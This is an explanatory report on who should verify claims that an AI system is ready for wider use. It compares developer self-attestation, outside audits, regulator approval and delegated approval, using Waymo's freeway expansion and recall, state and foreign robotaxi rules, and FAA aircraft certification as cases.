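# Who should verify claims that an AI system is ready for wider use: developers, outside auditors or regulators

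## What a scope expansion is, and three ways to check one

Developers usually release AI systems in stages. They first limit a system to particular places, conditions, users or tasks, sometimes because a regulator has approved only those and sometimes because they have tested only those. These limits are the system's approved scope. A scope expansion extends the system's use beyond them, for example to a new road or a new group of patients. Someone then has to claim that the system can handle the wider use, and the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator may have to check that claim. Industries differ in who does the checking. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, while aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a changed design.

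### A robotaxi leaves the city streets

Suppose a regulator has approved a driverless taxi (robotaxi) for city streets by day. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to work. The robotaxi's maker has a good safety record inside its ODD and now wants to add motorways at night. How much of that record applies to the new conditions?

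Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a close real counterpart. Through March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, as reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. They first removed about a quarter of the reports from the federal crash data because these described either no real crash on a public road or a crash with the automation switched off. The evidence within the old scope is therefore strong, but Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways (motorways) because the company has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison.

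The new scope can be safer than the old in some ways and more dangerous in others. Across the 50 most populous US urban areas, Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes on surface streets at 2.3 times the rate on motorways, so a robotaxi has to match a safer human driver on the motorway than in town. Night driving is more dangerous. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that human crash rates on surface streets between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays, and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends. Waymo's fleet had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in every time window they examined. That is good evidence about streets at night, and the daytime robotaxi in the example lacks even that. But it isn't evidence about motorways at night. Road crews often close motorway lanes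 at night, when traffic is light, and a car that has driven on motorways only by day and in the dark only in town may seldom have met a half-closed motorway.

Rare failures, meanwhile, may not appear in a trial. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, or about one every 4.3 million miles. If the robotaxi's true rate were twice that, and crashes happened at random at a constant rate, it would still have about a 63% chance (e^(−0.46)) of completing a million motorway miles in trials without one. Fatal crashes are even rarer, and after 220 million miles Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for them.

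Insurers run into the same gap when they have to price a robotaxi's liability in a city it has never driven in. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from the actuary's usual tool, a credibility weight. In its simplest form the weight on a city's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is the number of crashes seen there and τ² measures how much crash rates vary between cities (on a logarithmic scale). The remaining 1 − Z goes to the average of all the cities. In a new city N is zero, so Z is zero, and the insurer borrows the entire estimate from elsewhere. Jang applied a fuller version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and got weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Even an established city's own record counted for less than half.

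Borrowing evidence from other cities predicted better than treating each city alone, so the old evidence has some value. How much depends on how similar the old and new places are, which is hard to measure. Jang estimates that a learned measure of similarity would show a detectable advantage only with about twelve cities in service. Each software release can also change the risk, and part of any long record comes from software the cars no longer run.

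The expansion can also make false an assumption that a safeguard depends on. For example, a driverless car can deal with trouble by stopping. A stopped car is mostly a nuisance on a slow city street, but a lorry could hit it in the middle lane of a motorway at night.

Waymo expanded to freeways gradually. It first drove them with a specialist on board. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) describes the next stage, in which the driver's seat was empty and only employees rode. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reported more than a year of testing with employees and their guests before the public launch in November 2025. Waymo's launch announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), cited "millions of miles logged on freeways" as the basis for the company's confidence. Insurance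 Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the service ran 24 hours a day.

The problems began five months later, in construction zones. Waymo gave the dates in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into lanes under active construction. The software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the works, or both. The safeguard of moving away from a hazard assumes that the next lane is safer.

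The recall covered the 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo changed the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. On 17 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered the company off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). These freeway problems would have been hard to predict from Waymo's excellent record on city streets.

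### The same gap elsewhere

An airline may want to fly a twin-engined airliner across an ocean after years of use on routes close to airports. The aircraft is the same, but if an engine fails, the crew can no longer count on landing soon, because there may be no airport nearby. The regulator's approval of the design, called a type certificate, does not by itself establish that the aircraft can fly for hours on the remaining engine.

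For a diagnostic device, the only change may be in the patients. Regulators clear such a device for stated indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker may market it. For example, software that detects an eye disease in photographs might catch 90% of true cases and correctly clear 90% of healthy eyes. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 79% of its alarms would be right. In a high-street pharmacy where 3% of customers have it, only about 22% of the same software's alarms would be right. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that pharmacy staff take photographs as well as clinic staff do.

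A language model's scope can expand in more ways at once than an airliner's or an eye scanner's. A developer may release a model as a chat assistant for adults, then open it to schoolchildren, then connect it to a web browser and a payment system, then let it work for hours without anyone approving each step. Tests of single answers reveal little about how the model will handle long chains of actions. Greater autonomy also removes what was often the safeguard, a person who read the answer before acting on it. If no regulator has approved the model, the developer's model card may be the only statement of its original scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse once a key assumption fails. The same rule would work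 for the airliner and the eye scanner.

### Who tests, who judges, who can refuse

In self-attestation, the developer tests its own system and signs a claim that it is fit. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces on this point, an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that a product has met specified requirements, and it carries no legal guarantee of its own. US vehicle law uses the term "self-certification", which Electropedia's *first-party attestation* marks as deprecated because certification should come from outside bodies. Having specified requirements matters more than which term is used. In Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that driverless cars had no performance standards, so their makers had nothing to certify against.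 A developer in that position signs a claim that it has met a test it designed itself.

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor a regulator does the checking, usually for a fee from the developer. Brundage and colleagues favour such audits for the most advanced AI companies, which would otherwise be "checking their own homework", but they also want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Levine had suggested one such arrangement, in which developers would pay their fees to the licensing authority, which would fund the panel of experts.

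Regulator demonstration means the developer must satisfy a public authority, with evidence or a witnessed test, before the wider use begins. Delegation is a hybrid in which the law still requires an official finding, but the regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff make it on the regulator's behalf.

These labels don't separate who runs the tests, who judges the results, and who can refuse. ISO (2020) drew similar distinctions when it revised its standard, adding separate terms for verification, decision and independence. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker of driverless cars that wants to make one of the listed changes, such as adding a new type of road, does its own testing and certifies that it is satisfied the cars are safe, which is self-attestation. The DMV then reviews the maker's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that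 the system is safe enough for the stated use, and may consult outside experts, which adds an element of audit. The maker may not deploy the change until the DMV approves it, so calling the whole process "self-certification" would describe the testing correctly but miss the DMV's power to refuse.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who judges the results | Who can refuse before the wider use begins |
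|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Developer | Developer | Only the developer; a regulator can act afterwards |
| Third-party audit | Developer, auditor or both | Auditor | The auditor can withhold its approval, which stops the expansion only if a law, contract or insurer requires it |
| Regulator demonstration | Usually the developer, sometimes with officials watching | Regulator | Regulator |
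| Delegation | Developer | Developer's staff, acting for the regulator | The same staff, or the regulator where it keeps the decision |

In three of the four rows, the developer does most or all of the testing, and even an auditor may have to rely on what the developer provides. The arrangements therefore differ more in who reviews the evidence and what that reviewer can stop than in where the evidence comes from. The reviewer also needs a standard, and a regulator's may be vague. California's test is whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", and Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define the phrase.

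### What counts as failure

A verification arrangement can fail by letting a false claim through, as when a developer says its system is fit despite its own evidence to the contrary, or describes tests it has not done. It can also fail when everyone is honest but nobody looks for an important hazard. Penalties and access to raw data may deter or expose a false claim, but finding an overlooked hazard takes someone who knows enough to think of it. Waymo's recall looks like a case of a missed hazard, since the filing contains no sign that the company knew of the fault when it opened freeways to the public. The company's own safety committee also restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, months before the DMV's order.

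The fair way to judge a check is to ask whether a competent checker, with the information obtainable at the time, would have refused the expansion or asked for more information. A crash after an expansion does not prove that the check failed, because no check removes all risk.

Needless delay is the opposite failure, and the hardest to observe, because the people a safer system would have spared never find out. Waymo cites a simulation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars early, when they were slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is serious, but it assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers, which still needs to be checked for motorways at night.

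Some waits for approval are needed. Two California agencies had to approve the same Waymo expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of the state. The DMV approved it in 2025, but the Public Utilities Commission did not do so until August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Whether the second review wasted those months depends on whether it could have found anything the first had not, and on whether the cars were ready to go. Waymo said it would not launch in all of the new areas at once.

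Several kinds of evidence help show how often each arrangement fails, and none is enough alone. Theory can predict what a signed claim or a paid audit is worth if people follow their incentives, but not how closely they follow them. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one factor, such as who pays the auditor, though often in trades very different from AI. Recall records cover thousands of products and let researchers compare failure rates between routes to market, but riskier products may take different routes. Investigations of accidents and frauds can establish who knew what and when, but they give no failure rate because investigators study cases where something has already gone wrong. Outside tests of a developer's own claims are the most direct evidence, but they cover only the claims that outsiders have had the access and money to test.

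## Self-driving vehicles: what must be shown before driving somewhere new

Since the 1960s, US federal law has required carmakers themselves to certify, with a label on each vehicle, that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, airbags and other features. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve new models before they go on sale. It buys and tests some vehicles already on the market, investigates suspected defects, and can order recalls. A carmaker breaks the law if it certifies a vehicle that it has reason to know does not meet the standards.

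Self-certification suits brakes because the brake standard contains a numerical test. The maker and NHTSA can each run the same stop from the same speed and compare results. No such test exists for driving. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the standards as designed mainly around vehicles with human drivers. Such standards can leave driving ability to be checked through licensing. A robotaxi that cannot recognise a closed lane may therefore carry a truthful certification label. If its maker adds motorways at night without changing the car's equipment, the maker has nothing new to certify, because the label does not cover where the car drives.

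### The missing federal driving test

NHTSA has been working towards a test for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and measure the safety of driving systems. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national scheme for evaluating and overseeing them. Neither produced a binding standard.

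The current attempt is titled "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules puts it at the "prerule" stage and gives October 2026 as the date for a first notice. NHTSA does not appear to have issued the notice by early December, and the notice would only ask for comments. The agency eventually wants a list of "behavioral competencies", things a driving system must be able to do, with an objective and repeatable test for each. It expects the tests to address the areas in which the system would be the sole driver. If the final rule keeps this, a car's scope could become part of what its maker certifies.

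NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish the safety rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he said the aim was for a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Such rules would answer Jason Levine's complaint that makers of driverless cars have nothing to certify against, but they would not change who runs the test or who signs the certificate.

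The rules that NHTSA proposed in 2026 mostly concern equipment, and a car could comply with all three described here and still drive into roadworks. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) adapts a standard on gear selection to cars that drive themselves. In June the agency proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla sell its Cybercab. In October it proposed equipment rules for automated vehicles that include cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

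A standard might also come from abroad. NHTSA has invited comments on a draft global regulation for driving systems, which a United Nations forum expected to vote on in 2026. But a country that agrees to such a regulation commits only to starting its own process for adopting it, and may later explain why it can't adopt it.

For now, federal regulators check how software drives only after it is on the road. NHTSA can treat bad driving by software as a defect, which is how Waymo came to recall its freeway-capable cars, but it usually needs incidents first. Federal law stops a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers. Since no federal standard covers driving, states have been able to write their own rules, which differ widely.

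### California: seven changes that need approval

California has the most detailed procedure. The DMV completed a new version on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that already has a permit must apply to amend it before it makes any of these changes:

1. giving the vehicle a different level of automation, on the scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE International publishes;
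2. driving on a type of road that the permit does not include;
3. raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the one on the permit;
4. driving in a new geographic area;
5. removing a restriction, for example one that keeps the cars off the road in dense fog;
6. adding a different make or model of vehicle;
7. changing the days or hours of operation.

A robotaxi company with a permit for daytime driving on city streets would need an amendment to drive on motorways at night, because the road type, the hours and very likely the speed would change. The company cannot avoid the limit on speed increases by raising the speed in small steps, because the DMV measures each increase from the speed on the permit.

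The list does not include software changes. A company can replace the program that decides how its cars respond to traffic cones without applying, as long as the road types, places, hours and other listed conditions stay the same. This is understandable, since developers update their software often and the DMV could not review every release. But it means the procedure catches a move to somewhere new much more reliably than a change in the software driving the car.

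Once a change is on the list, the company does the testing. A maker of light vehicles must drive at least 25,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads. The minimum for low-speed shuttles is 10,000 miles, and for heavy trucks it is 250,000. Up to 200,000 of the truck miles may be in other states if the maker supplies the same reports on them, and 50,000 must be driverless miles in California. Testing must take place "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the DMV sets no minimum for the part that is new. A company with a large city network could apparently add motorways and still do most of its 25,000 miles in town. That distance is also far too short to show that serious crashes are rare.

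The company must also update its safety case, which has to cover functional safety (what happens when a component fails), safety of the intended function (hazards that arise even when every component works), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones looks like a failure in safety of the intended function, because the cars' software misjudged the zones although no part had broken. The data supporting the safety case may come from the road or from simulation.

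The California DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", so a company need only set out how its evidence supports its argument. The department also accepted that there is no single safety standard for driving systems, and it leaves each company to name the standards and methods it used. A reader could notice that such a description never mentions roadworks, but would find it much harder to tell that the company had left its worst test runs out of the data.

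The DMV can ask for any further information it thinks necessary, and it may consult outside experts. According to Inside Global Tech, companies commenting on the rules objected that the state was asking for more than the industry's own definition of a safety case requires, and they worried about outsiders reading confidential material. The DMV kept both provisions and said its contracts with the experts would protect the companies' secrets.

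The company certifies that it is satisfied the cars are safe, and whoever completes each plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury. This gives people a strong reason not to write something they know is false, but an engineer who sincerely and wrongly believes that the cars can handle roadworks does not commit perjury by saying so. The DMV can also respond to dishonesty faster than a prosecution could, by immediately suspending a company's permit if it misrepresents safety information, as it did with General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

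The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is complete, and another 30 to send back anything deficient. The $3,275 fee would not pay for much expert analysis. The DMV must approve a complete application if the company has done the testing "necessary to satisfy the department" that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The burden of proof therefore lies with the company, and the arrangement counts as regulator demonstration. But officials don't have to run or watch any tests, and almost everything they know about the new scope comes from the applicant.

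Regulators' strongest power may be the power to restrict a company after approving it. The DMV can cut back the roads, areas, hours or fleet it has allowed a company, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can also suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall for their driving system. The company regains permission when it convinces the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

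### Waymo's larger map

On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to carry passengers without a driver in much more of California, and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The approved area covers 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). The new rules came five months later, so neither their 25,000-mile minimum nor their safety-case requirement applied. Much as it would under those rules, the DMV considered whether the cars posed an unreasonable risk on the roads Waymo had described.

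Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road that a taxi might use, at all speed limits and hours, and in all weather except widespread snow or ice. The latest amendment changed only the map and the vehicle. Everything else was in the version that California's DMV approved in March 2025, eight months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Its permit therefore already covered freeways, and the company chose when to start. The state's list of seven changes applies only to expansions beyond the permit, and a company with a broad permit has few of those left to make.

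The same thing happened with places. Waymo told the state that it completes "a thorough validation process" before driving without a human in any new area. In August 2026, nine months after the DMV had approved Sacramento, Waymo was still validating its technology there, Maxwell reported. The DMV therefore relied on Waymo's record elsewhere and its way of preparing for a new city, not on a finished validation in Sacramento. That may have been reasonable, given how good the record was. But Waymo itself will judge whether its cars are ready for Sacramento, so for this last step California has something close to self-attestation. The new rules would at least have required some test miles there before Waymo applied.

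A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies that carry paying passengers but does not assess the driving. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a review of Waymo's passenger safety plan. The review covered how riders find the right car, how they reach a human for help, what the company does about a hostile person outside the vehicle, and whether all of this works for a blind passenger or one in a wheelchair. Staff asked Waymo for more information on how it stops children from riding alone and how it looks after riders during a major disruption. They found the answers responsive and approved the plan on 14 August 2026.

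Neither agency resolved an objection from San Diego's public transport authority, which warned that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolley tracks and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff replied that the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV, which had already given its approval. The transport authority also wanted local governments to have a say, but staff said the commission had settled that policy question in an earlier decision. Under the DMV's new rules, a company must notify local authorities of its roads, hours and starting date, but it does not need their consent.

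The two approvals were 266 days apart, but the commission was not responsible for all of that time. Waymo took 68 days to file its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Staff then took 93 days to ask their questions, Waymo answered in 14, and staff needed another 91 to approve. Staff had handled Waymo's two previous expansions in about six and eight weeks. Their questions about children and disruptions were sensible, but they could presumably have asked them in February.

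The delay probably made no difference in Sacramento, because Waymo wasn't ready to start there. It may have set back the San Diego launch by some weeks. A Waymo spokesperson had told CBS News to expect the first riders in San Diego in mid-2026, and in August the company was still preparing to start later that summer. Those weeks matter if the cars are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo calculates. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California were among the 29 organisations and individuals who wrote in support.

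### Texas, Nevada, the European Union and Britain

Texas requires much less. Until recently, a company could run driverless cars there without any state permit. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before offering commercial driverless service. A company obtains it by submitting its own statement that its vehicles can, among other things, obey traffic law, meet federal standards and bring themselves to a safe state if the driving system fails. It must also have a plan for dealing with police and fire crews. The law sets no minimum test mileage and does not require a safety case. The department can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but an authorised company decides for itself when its cars are ready for another Texan city.

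In August 2026, Nevada's Transportation Authority approved three companies to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026) lists fleet limits for the first twelve months of 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. The companies need the authority's prior approval for any change to the approved operational design domain, the boundary or the operating parameters. As written, this requirement is broader than California's list. The conditions in the announcement mostly cover inspections, insurance, fares, record-keeping and access for disabled people, and do not include a driving test.

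A cap on the fleet is useful because a check can miss problems, and the cap limits how many people they can affect. It would be more useful if it grew with the evidence. Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the three companies, but its cap is a fifth of Tesla's, and the announcement contains no explanation.

Unlike American law, European Union law requires a maker to get type approval from a national authority before it can sell a vehicle, and Regulation 2022/1426 applies this to fully automated driving systems. The maker describes the system's operational design domain and its safety concept. The authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that works on its behalf), assesses the concept, audits the company's safety management, and conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. Officials therefore see some of the driving themselves, which California's officials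 are not required to do.

The regulation also suggests an indicative target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation, although a maker may justify a different measure. At an average of 30 mph, that is 300 million miles, more than Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by March 2026, so no company could demonstrate it by test driving before launch. The authority therefore has to judge an argument built from simulations, selected scenarios and a modest number of real miles, much as the DMV does. When a maker later changes something in its approved documents, it must tell the authority, which decides whether the change needs new tests and an extension of the approval. National and local governments still have a say in where the vehicles may run. The regulation originally covered only small series of at most 1,500 cars of one type a year, so the EU, like Nevada, began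 by limiting the damage that a wrong approval could do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties approval to scope most explicitly. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company commits a crime if it falsifies or withholds information relevant to safety, and the penalties are heavier if someone is then killed or seriously injured. The offence of withholding goes further than California's signature, which covers what is in a report but may not cover what the company left out. The British scheme has hardly any record to judge it by, and ministers have been aiming to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

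### The argument for one national rule

American developers want a single federal framework, and NHTSA agrees with them that companies now face a "patchwork" of state laws. A self-driving truck travelling from Dallas to Los Angeles passes through several legal regimes in two days. California's reporting duties overlap with federal ones, and Inside Global Tech warns companies to allow for regulatory lead time when they plan a change that needs a new permit. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have also met public wariness and lawsuits as they move from testing into service. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports that numerous bills in Congress could create a federal framework and make it easier for NHTSA to exempt unusual vehicles from its standards.

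Besides convenience, expertise is a good reason to have one national agency review safety cases for driving systems. Few people know how to find the flaws in one. A national agency could hire enough of them to do the job properly, but fifty state motor vehicle departments almost certainly could not.

The Center for Auto Safety replies that a national rule must contain actual standards. Levine's complaint about missing performance standards is stronger here, because a federal law that overrode the states' rules would remove the only standards there are. The group opposed bills in 2017 and 2018 that would have restricted the states before NHTSA had any driving standard of its own. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from an association of city transport officials, accepts the idea of a national framework but calls for it to deal with conditions on urban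 streets and with emergency crews.

The centre has the stronger argument for now, mainly because Congress could override the states before NHTSA finishes its driving tests. If the tests came first, a uniform rule could be stricter than Texas's current rules and clearer than California's "unreasonable risk" standard. But NHTSA aims to finish by the end of the presidential term and has made little progress. If Congress overrode the states next year, a company could decide for itself that its cars were ready to drive on motorways at night, and the next outside check would be a federal defect investigation.

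## Aircraft: changed designs, delegated engineers and longer flights over water

A US robotaxi company needs no federal approval to drive on a new kind of road. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft makers much more strictly. Its system covers new designs, later changes and some new uses of an unaltered aircraft, but the agency lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the official findings.

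### How the FAA approves a design

To get a type certificate for a new design, the maker must show that the design meets the safety regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020). A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, though the FAA can suspend or revoke it (Elias, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, 2021). The maker also needs a production certificate to build the aircraft, and every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

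A maker that changes its own design applies for an amended type certificate. Another company that wants to modify the aircraft, such as one that converts passenger jets into freighters, applies for a supplemental one. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the current federal regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can agree in advance on a method for approving minor changes, so that the company doesn't have to submit its data first. All other changes are major, and the applicant must supply the data, show that the change meets the rules and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA must also accept the evidence behind that statement.

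Software changes are sorted in the same way, whereas California's list of changes that need approval for driverless cars omits them. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to apply for a new certificate. Going from four engines to two, or making the aircraft supersonic, would normally require one.

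### Old standards or new ones

Safety standards get stricter over the years, so the FAA needs a way to decide which ones a changed aircraft must meet. It adopted the Changed Product Rule in 2000 because companies were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. The change and every area it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies. But a company may keep an older standard if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", that an area is unaffected, or that meeting the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical.

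A change is automatically significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The assumptions test is well suited to scope expansions because it can catch a new use even when the hardware is the same. FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a guide for applicants, lists a higher maximum altitude and flight in icing conditions as examples. Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting a big change into small steps. If a company adds 5% to an aircraft's weight after earlier increases of 4% and 3% under the old standards, the FAA treats the change as about 12%, which is over its 10% threshold for significance.

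A company that wants to convert a passenger jet into a freighter first names the exact version of the aircraft it will modify and checks that the conversion doesn't need a new type certificate. If it chooses to meet all the latest standards, it can skip most of the remaining steps. Otherwise it groups the changes that depend on one another, which in this case are a large cargo door, a redesigned floor and a barrier to hold the cargo in a crash. The group counts as a significant change because the conversion alters the airframe and because the original designers assumed the aircraft would carry passengers. The company then lists every affected area, including parts it hasn't modified, and must meet the latest standard in each one or justify an exception.

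In the FAA's worked example, the exception concerns a sudden loss of cabin pressure, which can break the floor. The newer standard requires an aircraft to withstand a hole of 5.74 square feet in the fuselage. The original aircraft could withstand 1.1 square feet, and the converted aircraft could withstand 3.65 at the front and 2.65 at the back. Large jets had had four such accidents in 200 million departures. The applicant expected to build more than 2,000 aircraft, each flying twice a day. At the historical rate, that fleet would have about one accident every 34 years. Full compliance would have required major changes to the floor beams. The FAA accepted that these changes were impractical and let the company keep the old standard.

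A similar calculation led to the opposite answer for a company that wanted to lengthen an airliner by 20 feet and change the wiring of its fuel tanks. Large jets had had 18 fuel-tank explosions in 200 million departures. At that rate, 2,000 aircraft each flying five times a day would have about one explosion every three years. Meeting the newer standard would have cost little, and the FAA required it.

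Both answers look reasonable, but they depend on an accident history. A new kind of hazard has no accident history, so the same arithmetic would put its risk at zero. The FAA can write "special conditions" for a novel feature that existing standards don't cover, but only if somebody notices that it is novel.

The company has a lot of influence over what the FAA notices. It proposes how to classify the change, which areas are affected and which exceptions apply, and the FAA accepts or rejects each proposal. The Special Committee that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification after two fatal crashes found that what Boeing told the FAA early on helped determine the type of certificate and which parts the agency would check itself. The experts it interviewed did not think a completely new certificate would have made the aircraft safer. The committee still wanted the FAA to examine more closely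 how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft, and the combined effect of many changes over the years.

Congress ordered a review of the rule in 2020. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommends clearer definitions and a repeatable method for finding all the affected areas. It also proposes public notice and comment on exceptions that the FAA grants because compliance would be impractical. This may be the most useful proposal, since outsiders could then challenge a calculation like the one about the freighter's floor. These changes are still only recommendations more than five years after Congress ordered the review.

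### Company engineers who act for the FAA

US aviation agencies have relied on private individuals to examine and test aircraft since the 1920s. The present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Under it, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorises the unit to make findings on the agency's behalf. Legally, these employees represent the FAA and act independently of the company, but the company pays them.

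What a unit may approve depends on its authorisation. In March 2021, 13 manufacturers could carry out type certification work on their own products and 19 could do production certification, according to Elias. Boeing had authority for both, and for airworthiness certificates. The FAA decides which standards a changed design must meet and which parts of a project to check itself. On the 737 MAX it initially delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans and kept 58, though the split changed over the five-year project. The FAA can reverse a unit's finding, or withdraw its authority at any time.

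The FAA delegates partly because it has too much to approve. By the Special Committee's figures, it issued more than 17,000 approvals for designs, modifications, parts and equipment from 2013 to 2017, or about 14 every working day. Its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly dealt with Boeing's airliners had about 40 staff. The FAA also delegates because the engineers who know a new control system best usually work for the company that designed it. It argues that leaving routine work to them lets it concentrate on safety-critical questions and new technology.

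This argument is convincing for routine work, such as checking a familiar kind of bracket against a familiar strength test. It is weaker when a finding requires judgement, because an engineer may have to tell a superior that an expensive design isn't good enough. The FAA also needs someone who can tell which questions are routine. Elias reports that in 2015 the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee the units. Employees' unions raised similar concerns that year.

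The Special Committee defended the system by pointing to the US airline fatality rate, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is good evidence that flying became much safer, but starting from 1996 makes the improvement look larger because a fuel-tank explosion that July killed all 230 people aboard TWA Flight 800. Better training, technology and air traffic control contributed to the fall, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much delegation helped or hurt.

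In 2018 Congress was still telling the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed two of those provisions and made it illegal to interfere with members of an ODA unit, for instance by putting undue pressure on them or giving them work unrelated to certification. It also required manufacturers to adopt FAA-approved safety management systems, and included provisions on selecting unit members, providing them with FAA safety advisers and protecting whistleblowers. These measures address pressure that someone can identify and report, but they don't change who decides an engineer's promotions.

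The FAA has taken back work it had delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it announced that Boeing and the agency would issue the certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, and it returned the work to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

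Alternating weeks were a good idea because they let the FAA compare two checkers on the same production lines. But Boeing knew it was being tested and might be less careful once the comparison ended. The announcement also contains no numbers. The trial tested whether Boeing could confirm that finished aircraft matched an approved design, which is much easier than judging whether a new design is safe.

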